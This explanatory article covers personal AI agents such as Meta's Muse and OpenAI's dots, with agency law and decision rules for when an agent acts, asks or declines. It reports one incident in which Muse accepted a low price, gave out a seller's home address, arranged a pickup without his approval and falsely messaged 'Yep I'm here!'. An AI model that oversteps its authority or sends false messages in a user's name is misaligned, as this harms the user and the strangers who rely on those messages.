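# Permission, memory and correction in AI agents that act for a user in everyday tasks

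## What a personal AI agent is and what it can reach

A personal AI agent is a computer program that carries out everyday tasks for one person through that person's own accounts. It may answer an email, arrange a meeting, book a flight or cancel a subscription. It is built on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which has learned to continue text from an enormous number of examples and can therefore answer questions and follow instructions. An agent can act on its answers, while a chatbot only gives them to the user. For example, a chatbot can help word an email, but an agent could in theory receive a colleague's note, work out a reply and send it on its own (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026).

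OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a consumer agent of this kind in July 2025, and its *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggested having the agent plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. This agent started a job when the user gave it one. Two newer agents, Muse from Meta (the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp) and dots from OpenAI, came out in September 2026 and keep working when nobody is talking to them.

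### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a user types "Find a dinner time that suits Ana and book a table." A chatbot and an agent would handle this with the same sort of language model. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) explains that the difference is that the agent's model runs "in a loop".

The model can't open a calendar. All it produces is text, and an ordinary program around it, which engineers call the harness, does the rest. The harness begins by putting together one long document for the model to read: the company's standing instructions, the user's request, today's date, a description of each available tool, and some stored notes about the user. The notes might record that Ana is a friend from an old job, that she is vegetarian, and that the user dislikes eating before seven. (Some agents look such facts up only when a task seems to need them.)

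The model reads all this and writes a short, structured request, in effect "calendar tool: show free evenings next week". The harness detects the format, runs the search and adds the result to the document, which now shows that Tuesday and Thursday are free. The model then rereads the whole document, including the new lines at the end, and writes the next request, a message offering Ana the two evenings. Ana picks Thursday, and her reply goes into the document. In further rounds, the agent searches for restaurants with vegetarian dishes, fills in a booking form for two people at half past seven, reads the confirmation page and puts an entry in the calendar. The loop ends when the model writes a plain reply to the user instead of a tool request. It can also stop early if it reaches the harness's limit on the number of rounds or if a step needs the user's approval.

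An agent can get round obstacles because the model receives the result of each step before choosing the next. If a restaurant is full, the refusal comes back as text and the model tries another. Mistakes also carry forward this way. Suppose the address book lists two Anas and the model picks the wrong one in its second round. The later steps all work and show no sign of the mistake, because this Ana is free that evening, the restaurant has a table, and the confirmation arrives.

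The eleven-word request leaves open whether the agent may write to Ana in the user's name or only compare calendars, whether it may pay a deposit if the only free restaurant requires one, and whether it may move a gym class to free up Wednesday. A human assistant who had known the user for a long time could settle most of this without asking, and otherwise would ask. The model works from the document, and unless that contains an instruction to stop and check, it will tend to act on whichever reading of the request seems most plausible.

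### Tools, connected accounts and time

A tool here is any function that the harness will run at the model's request. *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks*, from The Decoder, lists the tools that came with the 2025 product: a browser that shows pages as a person sees them, a text-only browser for simpler look-ups, a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) and direct access to APIs (the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another). The model chooses among them. To reserve the table, it might use an API if the restaurant takes bookings through a service that offers one. Otherwise, it can open the restaurant's website and fill in the form.

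Other tools, usually called connectors, link the agent to accounts the user already has. The user signs in once and agrees to a list of permissions, and the agent can then use the account without another sign-in. Users can adjust some of these permissions. For example, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, people choose whether Muse can only read their email or can also send it.

These switches grant more access than the task needs. Arranging dinner with Ana takes one message to one person, but a general permission to send mail covers everybody in the address book. Access to an account also includes its past records. Sataua quotes Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, who points out that an agent with access to a credit card immediately has all the earlier transactions as well. Unless the service offers something narrower, a user who connects a mailbox so that the agent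 can write to Ana also gives it years of messages from doctors, banks and relatives.

An agent can also reach services for which it has no ready-made connector. Muse has connectors for email and for other Meta apps, and it can link to a car or a home. Sheasha (2026) adds in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Muse can write its own connector for any other service that has an API. With a browser and a stored password, an agent can reach most of the remaining services. Ortiz (2026) reported on December 2 in *Dots opens up* that Dots can now sign in to websites with ChatGPT's password manager or with 1Password, a separate password service.

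The agent may also have to wait until tomorrow morning for Ana's answer, and the user won't watch the screen until then. Muse and dots both give each user a computer in the company's data centre, so the work continues when the phone is off. Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, suggests picturing Muse as a computer on Meta's servers that connects to the user's email, calendar or health information and can control them on command.

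Waiting for a reply is the simplest kind of background work. An agent may also run a task on a schedule, or start one that nobody asked for. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes an OpenAI demonstration in which a dot notices that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two deliveries with prices. The user picks one, and the dot prepares the order and waits for approval before placing it. Ortiz, who had long been sceptical of agents, set up a dot, gave it no further instructions and began receiving notifications that she found impressive.

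Unprompted work is convenient, but there is no request to check the agent's steps against. In the Ana case, those steps can be checked against the user's own sentence, however incomplete. When the dot spots a missed dinner, it has only an inference from a calendar about what the user would probably like. A suggestion based on that inference takes only a glance at the phone, but placing an order would have more serious consequences, which is presumably why the demonstration stops for approval where it does.

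### Muse and dots at the end of 2026

Meta launched Muse on September 8, 2026, for adults in the United States. Canada came next, and Vegvari (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union*, lists it among the countries that had the agent before the EU. Muse launched in the UK on November 24, with support for local shops and travel services, according to Levytam (2026) in *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK*. It launched in the European Union on December 7. People message Muse in its phone app, on the web or in WhatsApp. It is free for most tasks, with paid plans for heavier use. Faisal (2026), citing Reuters in *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU*, puts its downloads since September in the millions.

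Meta says its agent, Muse, can send email, book travel, fill in forms, negotiate the sale of a car and try to get a bill lowered. For payments it can use Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, which generates a single-use card number to keep the real one hidden. Muse also keeps facts about its user. In one of Meta's examples, which is similar to the dinner with Ana, the agent suggests a menu for a party and remembers the friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that the company plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

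OpenAI launched its dots on September 29. A dot is an agent with a name and a fuzzy cartoon body. Its setup is much like Muse's, with its own cloud computer and browser and, according to Keverenge, connections to more than 4,000 apps. The user can reach the same dot through ChatGPT or the workplace messaging apps Slack and Microsoft Teams, and can continue a conversation when switching between them. At first, the only individual subscribers who could have one were those on the expensive Pro plan outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

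On December 2, OpenAI opened dots to its Plus tier, which costs $20 a month (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). The same day, it began offering them to Plus and Pro users in the European countries it had previously left out. Plus users in the United States also gained Wallet, a feature that completes purchases inside ChatGPT with the user's approval. Users can choose which of a dot's actions need approval, see its current work, and stop or redirect a task. OpenAI has also said that each dot will get its own email address, so users can forward email threads to it.

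Much of the description above comes from the companies, whose launch demonstrations show tasks that went well. The independent trials are mostly by single journalists, each using one account. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, tried a dot on his own affairs. It turned down a radio request that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer, and helped to complete an insurance broker's form by finding the lease and looking things up on city websites. He was impressed. Trials like his show that current agents can do such errands, but not how often they get one wrong. Sheasha, one of Meta's engineers, writes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", and recalls that when the team first handed over their inboxes and calendars and let the agent run unattended, it "didn't always work out as planned".

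### Why an agent's mistake is a different kind of mistake

A chatbot asked for a restaurant may recommend one that closed last year. That is annoying, and wrong answers from chatbots can do real damage when people rely on them. But nothing happens until the user reads the answer, perhaps looks the place up, and decides what to do. An agent can act without this check unless somebody has built it in.

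The clearest harm from an agent's mistake is lost money. If the agent misreads "Thursday" and pays a non-refundable deposit for Tuesday, the user loses the deposit before hearing about it. Mistakes can also affect other people. A clumsy draft on the user's screen embarrasses nobody, but once the agent sends it, Ana reads it as a message from her friend and may cancel other plans to keep the evening free. She never agreed to deal with an agent and may not know that she is doing so. The harm can be more serious. In one sale on Facebook Marketplace, Muse gave a seller's home address to a buyer without the seller's knowledge.

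The user may also discover the mistake late. A chatbot's wrong answer appears on the screen immediately, but a wrong booking can sit in an unopened confirmation email until the user arrives at the restaurant. The delay matters because the consequences build up in the meantime. Ana arranges a babysitter, the free cancellation period runs out, and the agent may plan the rest of the week around a dinner on the wrong day.

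### Three questions

An agent's *access* is what it is technically able to read or do through the accounts connected to it. In the dinner example, that could mean the whole mailbox, every contact and the saved payment card. Its *authority* is what the user has entitled it to do, which is usually much narrower. In the example, it may look for free evenings, agree on one with Ana and reserve a table. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech, whom Sataua quotes, compares using an agent to "handing someone your keys and a to-do list". The keys represent access, and the list is the closer guide to authority, though it can be short, as the eleven words about Ana show.

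Much of what the agent stores will be *preferences*, meaning what the user tends to want. A preference is evidence about a choice, but it is not permission to make that choice. If the user has picked the same Italian restaurant for the last four dinners, the agent has a good reason to look there first for Thursday. But that pattern doesn't establish whether the agent may pay the restaurant a deposit, and it may be a poor guide to a dinner with someone who can't stand the place.

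How well a user can correct an agent's mistake depends largely on *reversibility*, meaning how fully, at what cost and for how long an action can be undone. If a restaurant allows free cancellation until Wednesday night, a booking is easy to undo on Monday. By Thursday afternoon it can hardly be undone, though the user may get part of the deposit back. The message to Ana can't be taken back at all, so the user can only send another one. Reading is also harder to undo than it looks. A user can disconnect the mailbox after the dinner, but as Bagheri says of data an agent has already seen, there is "no taking back".

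## What a user has authorised an agent to do

A user who types "Find a dinner time that suits Ana and book a table" gives the agent *express* authority to find a time and make a reservation. The user doesn't mention writing to Ana, but the agent can hardly learn which time suits her without asking, so it has *implied* authority to message her. It also has implied authority to give the restaurant a name and phone number, since restaurants usually ask for them.

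Implied authority covers what the task needs and what normally goes with it, but not everything that would help. Reading a year of Ana's old messages to learn what she eats might lead to a better dinner, and moving the gym class would free up Wednesday, but the agent can do the job without either. The deposit is a harder case. If most restaurants in town take a ten-dollar deposit, a person sent to book a table would probably pay it and mention it later. If the deposit were two hundred dollars, the same person would ring to ask first. The user's eleven-word request is the same in both cases, so the limits of implied authority depend partly on facts outside it: the sum, local custom, and how the user would react to an unexpected charge.

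A user can also give *standing* authorisation, which covers a class of future actions, such as "always accept calendar invitations from my sister". The agent then needs to ask fewer questions, but the user agrees before seeing any of the cases. If the sister later sends an invitation for a weekend abroad, the wording of the permission covers it, but it is much less clear that the user meant to give up a weekend. A habit of accepting her invitations is only a preference, not a standing authorisation.

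Finally, a user may approve an action afterwards that the agent had no authority to take. Suppose the agent pays the two-hundred-dollar deposit and reports it. A user who hasn't opened the notification hasn't approved the payment. If the user replies "fine", that approves this deposit but not future ones, although an agent that stores the reply may later treat it as permission for those too.

### How the law treats human agents

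Since long before software existed, courts have had to decide whether assistants, brokers and shop managers exceeded their authority. The resulting rules are called the law of agency. In this law, an *agent* is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the *principal*, and under that person's control. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised the US rules in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which courts often follow.

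Under the Restatement, agents have *actual authority* for an act if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to do it. Actual authority includes acts necessary or incidental to the principal's goal, and it can be express, implied or standing. Because the agent's belief must be reasonable, a principal can't rely on a private wish that the agent had no way of knowing, and an eager reading of vague instructions doesn't give the agent authority.

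*Apparent authority* protects the counterparty, the person or business the agent deals with. Suppose a car owner tells a dealer that her brother will handle the sale, and privately tells her brother not to go below $9,000. He sells the dealer the car for $8,000. He had no actual authority to do so, but the dealer can probably hold the owner to the price because the dealer reasonably relied on what she had said. The dealer's belief that the brother had authority has to trace back to the principal, here the owner. If only the brother had told the dealer that he was in charge, his word alone would not have bound her.

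In law, approval after the fact is called *ratification*, and it gives the act the same effect as if the agent had had authority all along. Two of its conditions carry over well to software. First, the principal (here, the user) must know the important facts, so a user who approves "dinner booked for Thursday" without hearing about the deposit has not clearly approved the deposit. Second, the principal must accept the whole transaction, so the user can't keep the table and disown the deposit that secured it.

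### Where the comparison fails

A personal AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense, because agency is a relationship between persons and software has no legal personality. In the Restatement's commentary, a computer program is an *instrumentality* of the person who uses it, like any other equipment. Air Canada in effect argued before a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own statements about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and held the airline liable.

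In practice, replacing a human agent with a language model removes some legal remedies. Human agents owe their principals loyalty and must stay within their authority. Those who overstep may have to pay for the damage, and the counterparty may also have a claim against them. A language model has no money or reputation to lose and cannot be taken to court, which leaves the user, the counterparty and the company that runs the software to bear any loss. Whether that company owes its users anything like an agent's loyalty is an open question, and it matters more when the company plans to earn a share of the transactions, as Meta does.

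The test of reasonable belief also needs some adjusting. A court can ask a human assistant what she thought her employer wanted, but people dispute whether a language model has beliefs, and its explanation of an action may not describe what produced it. A usable substitute is to ask what a careful person would have understood from the document the model was given, which consists of the request, the stored notes, the settings and the messages so far. This keeps most of what is valuable in the legal test, because the harness can save the document and someone else can read it afterwards.

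US law on electronic transactions largely skips the question of authority. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program, or other automated means, used to start an action or respond to a message without review by an individual. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or saw the terms. A program and a person can also form one. The drafters explain in their comments that people are generally responsible for the results of the tools they use. They had automated ordering systems in mind, but they foresaw programs that would learn and act more independently, and left courts to adapt the law to them.

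Under a similar rule in the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, nobody may deny a contract legal effect merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound. Attribution is clear for a vending machine or a company's order system, but less clear for an agent that writes its own messages and picks its own next step. A user who connected the account, wrote the request and left the agent running will still find it hard to argue that the result had nothing to do with them.

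The 1999 Act does offer relief for certain mistakes, but it has the other party in view. An individual who makes an error while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, such as typing 11 for 1 on a shop's website, can cancel if the system gave no chance to correct it and the individual acts promptly. When the user's own agent orders eleven, the individual hasn't made the error, and the provision probably doesn't help. (Who finally pays for an unwanted purchase also depends on card rules and refund terms.)

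The AI AGENT Act, or S. 5051, which reached the Senate in July 2026, deals with user agents more directly. It defines a "custodial user agent", a phrase that resembles one in the ACCESS Act, a bill that senators first introduced in 2019, before agents of this kind existed. The ACCESS Act would have let a user authorise a company, as a "custodial third-party agent", to manage their interactions, content and settings on a large platform. It would have barred the company from acting against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. Such a duty would supply part of what the law of tools lacks, because it falls on a company that a regulator can fine. S. 5051 will lapse when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law first.

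### The keyboard sale

These distinctions mattered in a sale on Facebook Marketplace in late September 2026. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, wanted to sell an MX Keys Mini keyboard and let Muse handle his listings for the day as an experiment. He told Sataua that he went into it "like a guinea pig".

EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Robb gave Muse his building's address as a pickup location and chose "Allow Always" when it asked for permission to send Marketplace messages, so that replies could go out without a new prompt each time. He expected the agent to ask again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit.

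Muse negotiated with a buyer, accepted what Robb called a "lowball price", gave out his address when the buyer asked for it, and agreed to a pickup that evening. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) describes what happened next, based on a screenshot of Muse's report to Robb. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm and sent several messages. At 9:27 Muse replied "Yep I'm here!" from Robb's account, though Robb was out. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. The Guardian, which reviewed messages from the exchange, reported a wait of about 20 minutes, which fits the times in the screenshot.

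Muse then sent the buyer an apology, again from Robb's account, and offered to try another day. Robb learned of this late that night. He told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him first. He and the buyer later made amends.

David Singleton, an executive in Meta's Superintelligence Labs, gave the company's first response, writing on X that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He added that in similar past reports, Muse turned out to have followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Robb disputed that this had happened in his case. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) points out that Singleton's remark was about other people's cases, but also that Robb's screenshots did not prove Muse had ignored a permission.

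Meta reviewed the activity with Robb, and Singleton later reported "no breach of privacy controls". Robb told reporters he had learned from the review that the standing permission covered a reply template containing his address. He also said Meta intended to make the permission prompt clearer.

### Did permission to reply cover the sale?

Robb put a keyboard up for sale on Marketplace, asked an agent to deal with interested buyers, and told it to stop asking before each message. On one reading, this permission to send replies without review was in practice permission to conduct the sale, because nearly everything on Marketplace happens through messages, including offers, counter-offers, addresses and times. He had also entered a pickup location, which is usually meant to tell a buyer where to come.

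Arntz (2026), writing for the security company Malwarebytes, gives the opposite reading in *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home*. Arntz sees in the incident a more general risk that an agent allowed to send replies on its own may also give out private details or arrange a meeting in the user's name, as if the one permission included the others. On this view, "reply" meant answering questions such as "Is it still available?" and "Does it work with a Mac?". Selling at a given price and inviting a stranger over are separate decisions, even though the agent also communicates them in replies.

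Both readings treat the evening as a single act, but the law of agency suggests judging each action separately. The first reading is strongest for the address. Robb supplied it for this purpose, and a human assistant with the same note might well have passed it on once a buyer had agreed to come. But Motor1's *Reached Right Into My Car*, a story about a seller who was robbed, reports that Facebook advises Marketplace users to meet in a public, well-lit place and not to share a home address. Custom helps to define implied authority, so Facebook's advice against the custom of sharing an address is some evidence against the first reading.

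The price is harder to defend. A listing gives an assistant good reason to think that the owner will sell at the listed price, but much less reason to think he will accept a lower one. None of the accounts mentions a minimum price from Robb, and without one a careful assistant would have asked him about the low offer. Some sellers would accept any price to get rid of a keyboard, but Robb hadn't said he would.

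The case that Robb authorised the appointment is even weaker. The agent needed some reason to believe he would be at home that evening before agreeing to a pickup, and the reporting gives none. The agent also told a waiting buyer "Yep I'm here!", which was false, and permission to send messages could not plausibly cover that. Muse called this message "my auto-reply" in its report to Robb, so it may have come from a more mechanical process than the negotiation did, which might explain the mistake but wouldn't make the message authorised.

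So Meta's finding and Robb's complaint are compatible. Meta's finding of "no breach of privacy controls" is about access, and the setting did allow the messages that were sent. Robb's complaint is about authority, and he has much the better case on the price, the appointment and the false reply. Reasonable people could disagree about the address.

The buyer had no reason to doubt that he had a deal. The messages came from Robb's account, under his name, and the reporting gives no sign that the buyer knew software was writing them. It is unclear whether an Ontario court would have enforced the deal, and a dispute over a used keyboard was unlikely to reach one, but Ontario's electronic commerce statute does allow a contract between an electronic agent and an individual. With a car or a flat, an unwanted "yes" could be expensive. Robb did not ratify the bargain. He objected as soon as he heard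 about it, and Muse's offer of another day was one more commitment made in his name without his approval.

Muse's design made the misunderstanding easier. Meta requires a separate approval for each purchase, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). But Robb was selling, and a Marketplace sale needed only the permission to send messages. For many people, selling is a bigger step than ordering a lamp, because they part with property and may have to open the door to a stranger. A user who knew that Muse asked for approval before every purchase could reasonably have expected it to ask before a sale too. The permission was defined by the tool (sending messages) rather than the effect of the action (selling something and arranging a visit), and a clearer prompt would help only if it stated that effect.

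### What developers ask of their models

Settings can't cover every case, so developers also write general guidance on how far a model may go beyond the words of a request. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. It centres on the "chain of command", which ranks whose instructions apply when those of OpenAI, an app developer and a user conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* extends this to incomplete instructions. When the model works as an agent, OpenAI expects it to fill in missing details on its own while carefully controlling side effects. For example, choosing between two restaurants fills in a detail, while giving out a home address has a side effect that can't be undone.

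OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and organised it around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models that take more consequential actions need to understand what people intend and value, not only the instructions they receive. A new section titled "consider context carefully" covers how past conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's view of what a person wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

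Context makes implied authority easier to judge, since a model with information that its user dislikes visitors will be more cautious about inviting one. But the more material a model has for guessing at a user's intentions, the more easily it can infer permission that nobody gave. The pickup address was good evidence of where Robb would hand over a keyboard, but it didn't indicate that he wanted to do so that night.

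Under an earlier edition (OpenAI, 2025), the user and the model were to agree on a "scope of autonomy" before a long autonomous task began. This covered which smaller goals the model could pursue, what side effects and spending were acceptable, and when it had to stop and ask. For the keyboard, the agreement might have included a lowest price, a public meeting place and a rule that Robb confirms the time. Writing this would take perhaps a minute, but people use agents to avoid this sort of planning, and they rarely know in advance which limit will matter.

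Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a constitution for them in January 2026. It asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to respect standards that users hold but would not think to mention. It also says that a good professional stays within the scope of what they have been asked and authorised to do. The constitution distinguishes the people whose instructions count from everyone else in a conversation. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should treat them as information, not orders. The same principle applies when an agent handles a Marketplace chat for a seller. If a buyer asks "What's your address?", the agent should treat the question as information, and only the seller can authorise the answer.

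Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, puts human control above finishing the task. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, in THE Journal, reports that a model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. In the dinner example, an agent that isn't allowed to pay deposits would return without a booking if every restaurant required a deposit. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intended a revised version to guide development from 2027.

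None of these three companies makes Muse, and a written norm is only a statement of what the developer wants. OpenAI concedes that its models in current use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new Spec with the old one line by line and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the examples have answers that several considerations already settle, so they teach little about difficult cases (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). An agent that empties its user's bank account to buy a keyboard would be one of these easy examples. A more useful example would be a seller who has typed in a pickup address, chosen "Allow Always" and gone out for the evening.

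## When an agent should act, ask first or decline

Suppose the agent finds a table for Thursday, but the restaurant requires a $40 deposit. The agent can pay and risk wasting the user's money, ask and interrupt the user, or leave the booking alone and risk losing the table. Researchers were studying this choice decades before language models could make bookings, using programs that sorted email and filled in calendars.

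### The "tell-me" and "do-it" thresholds

Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT's Media Lab, built software agents in the early 1990s. In a 1994 article, which Brandeis University's *Agents* summarises for students, she named two problems that an agent has to solve. The first is competence, or how the agent learns when and how to help, and the second is trust, or how a user can feel comfortable delegating to it. She addressed trust partly by letting the user control two numbers.

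*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes a calendar agent that recorded each meeting invitation and what the user did about it. When a new invitation arrived, the agent looked up the most similar past cases (five, say), chose the response best supported by them, and calculated a confidence score. The score was high if the cases closely resembled the new one and the user had handled them the same way. If the score was above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggested its response to the user. If it was also above the higher "do-it" threshold, the agent acted without asking and kept a record the user could inspect later. If it was below both, the agent showed a suggestion only on demand.

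The user set the two thresholds separately for each kind of action, and could choose a higher "do-it" threshold for actions that were harder to reverse. Maes explained in an interview archived by Elon University that an agent should have less freedom in tasks where a mistake would be more serious.

Confidence thresholds only help if an agent is less confident when it is wrong. Maes and Kozierok tested seven calendar agents on several months' worth of scheduling problems with simulated users. All seven learned to make mostly correct predictions. Their confidence was usually high when they were right and nearly always low when they were wrong. They expected the agents to need longer with real users, who are less consistent.

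A "do-it" threshold is also an odd standing authorisation. Someone who sets it at 90% for accepting invitations has permitted the agent to accept any invitation when its confidence is at least 90%, and has agreed in advance to an occasional mistake.

### Acting, asking and doing nothing

Maes let the user set the thresholds. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, showed how to calculate them by weighing benefits against drawbacks. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that analysed each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it opened the calendar with a draft appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

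Horvitz gave each possible outcome a *utility*, a number from zero to one for how good it is for the user. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, the expected utility of acting is

p × (utility of acting when the user wants it) + (1 − p) × (utility of acting when the user doesn't).

The same kind of formula gives a score for asking and for doing nothing, and the program should pick the option with the highest score. In an invented example, acting is worth 1 if the user wants an appointment and 0 if not. Asking is worth 0.8 and 0.6, because a question slightly delays a user who wants the service and slightly annoys one who doesn't. Doing nothing is worth 0.2 and 0.9. If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, LookOut should do nothing when p is below one third, ask when it is between one third and three quarters, and act when it is higher.

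Both thresholds depend on the situation. The threshold for acting rises when the user is deep in other work, because an unwanted calendar window does more harm then. It falls when the user is in a hurry and a missed chance to help matters more. LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

The program could also do less when it was unsure. If it couldn't work out the date of a meeting from an email, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. An agent booking dinner can similarly fill in the restaurant's form and stop before paying the deposit.

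### A rule for a single action

A simpler version of this calculation works for an agent that has already chosen an action and has to decide whether to check it with the user. It needs four quantities:

- q is the chance that the action is wrong.
- L is the loss if a wrong action goes ahead.
- c is the cost of asking, mostly the user's time and attention.
- d is the chance that the user, when asked, notices that the action is wrong and stops it.

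If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is q × L. If it asks, the user pays c for certain, and a mistake still gets through with probability q × (1 − d), so the expected cost is c + q × (1 − d) × L. Asking is cheaper when

q × d × L > c.

The left side is the loss that the question can be expected to prevent. Decision theorists call this kind of quantity the *value of information*, meaning how much better a decision should turn out because of what one learns first. Dividing both sides by d × L gives the threshold c / (d × L), and the agent should ask whenever q is greater than that.

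Suppose a user values the attention needed to answer a question at 50 cents. The table gives the chance of error above which the agent should ask, for a calendar mistake that costs $5 to fix and for a non-refundable $400 fare.

| Possible loss | User catches 60% of errors | User catches 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| $5 calendar slip | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| $400 non-refundable fare | 0.21% | 0.42% |

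The agent can make the calendar entry even if it is fairly unsure. It should buy the fare for the more careful user without asking only if it would be wrong less than about once in 480 purchases. The loss, L, depends heavily on whether the mistake can be undone. If the airline refunds tickets cancelled within a day and the user will see the confirmation in time, L may be closer to $5 than to $400.

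Halving d doubles both thresholds, because a question to a user who approves almost anything still costs 50 cents but prevents less loss. That user remains at greater risk. With a 5% chance of error on the fare, the expected loss is $20 if the agent buys it without asking, $8.50 if it asks a user who catches 60% of errors, and $14.50 if it asks one who catches 30%. Even 30% may be too high, since paid testers in a coding study caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). At that rate, the threshold for the calendar slip would be about 74%, so the agent would hardly ever have reason to ask about one.

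The same arithmetic shows when to decline. Suppose that buying the right fare is worth $30 to the user in saved effort, and that buying nothing is worth zero. With a user who catches 60% of errors, asking is worse than doing nothing once q passes about 15.5%, because too many bad purchases would get through even with the question. So the agent should buy the fare on its own below 0.21%, ask between 0.21% and 15.5%, and above that leave the purchase to the user. If the user catches only 30%, the range in which asking is best shrinks at both ends, to between 0.42% and 9.5%. (An agent that declines also has to tell the user, who may otherwise set off for the airport without a ticket.)

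### Tests of the calculation

Several groups have recently built this kind of calculation into language-model agents. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) weighed the expected gain from a question against the effort it demands of the user in four settings: the game Twenty Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Their method consistently matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. They call fixed confidence thresholds brittle because someone has to retune them for every task. This criticism also applies to Maes's design, which left the tuning to the user.

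*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adds that when the user can easily correct a mistake afterwards, it may be best for the agent to act on the request and let the user object. On ADAPT, a test of how well an assistant satisfies people's preferences, the paper's method scored 56–59%. A system trained specifically to ask clarifying questions scored 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The method also scored about 6 points higher than an assistant that always asked, so asking more questions doesn't necessarily improve the result.

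People also give wrong answers, for example by misreading a prompt or refusing a good booking because they don't recognise the restaurant's name. *CAPTURE* (2026), a study of agents that rely on stored preferences, includes a mathematical model in which an agent incurs a fixed penalty for asking and then acts on an answer that may be wrong. In this model, asking is worthwhile only if the agent's own chance of error is greater than the answer's chance of error plus the penalty. *CAPTURE* notes that this result is not evidence about how accurate real answers are.

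### What the rule leaves out

The chance of error, q, is the hardest number to estimate. Maes's agent could compare a new case with what its user had done before. A language model that has never booked a trip for this user has no such record, and it may be wrong in cases it does not flag as uncertain. In the case of the two Anas, the agent picked the wrong contact and carried on. Its estimate of q for the message would have been low because it had missed the other Ana.

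An agent's poor estimate of its chance of error does more damage when the stakes are high. For a $5 mistake, the agent only has to tell whether that chance is well above or below one in six, so a rough guess may be enough. For the $400 fare, it would have to tell one error in a thousand from one in a hundred, which is hard on an unfamiliar errand. For large, irreversible payments, asking every time is more sensible than relying on the calculation.

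The cost of asking isn't fixed either. A question at three in the morning costs more than 50 cents, but if the agent waits until breakfast for the answer, the fare may have gone up. The tenth question of the day annoys the user more than the first, and the user probably reads it less carefully, so c rises and d falls. An agent can avoid some of this cost by asking about the evening, the restaurant and the deposit in one question.

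L, as defined here, is the user's loss. For the keyboard sale, it would include what Matt Robb might lose, but not the evening lost by the buyer who waited outside his building. An agent could add other people's losses to L, but it usually knows even less about them than about its user's, and those people haven't agreed to bear the risk. The agent therefore has reason to ask sooner when an action affects someone else.

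People want to make some choices themselves, even if the agent would choose correctly. For example, an agent might predict which birthday present a user would pick for his daughter, but he might still want to pick it himself. Here q is close to zero, so the rule would tell the agent to go ahead.

In Horvitz's model, an agent asks a question to learn what the user wants. When the agent has access to the user's accounts, a "yes" can also give it permission it didn't have before. If the user has said never to pay deposits, the agent isn't entitled to pay one, even if it is 99.9% sure she would like the restaurant. The model's calculation is useful for choosing among actions the user has already authorised, but it doesn't give the agent permission to take others.

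### Levels of user involvement

The designers of most products decide roughly how much the user should take part, rather than having the agent calculate anything like this for each action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts the possibilities into five levels, named after the user's role. The examples here apply the levels to the dinner with Ana.

| Level | User's role | Dinner with Ana |
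|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the evening, and the agent looks up opening hours on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user writes to Ana while the agent compares restaurants, and the user can take over at any point. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the errand and asks what food and price range the user has in mind. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent picks a restaurant and asks only for a yes to the deposit. |
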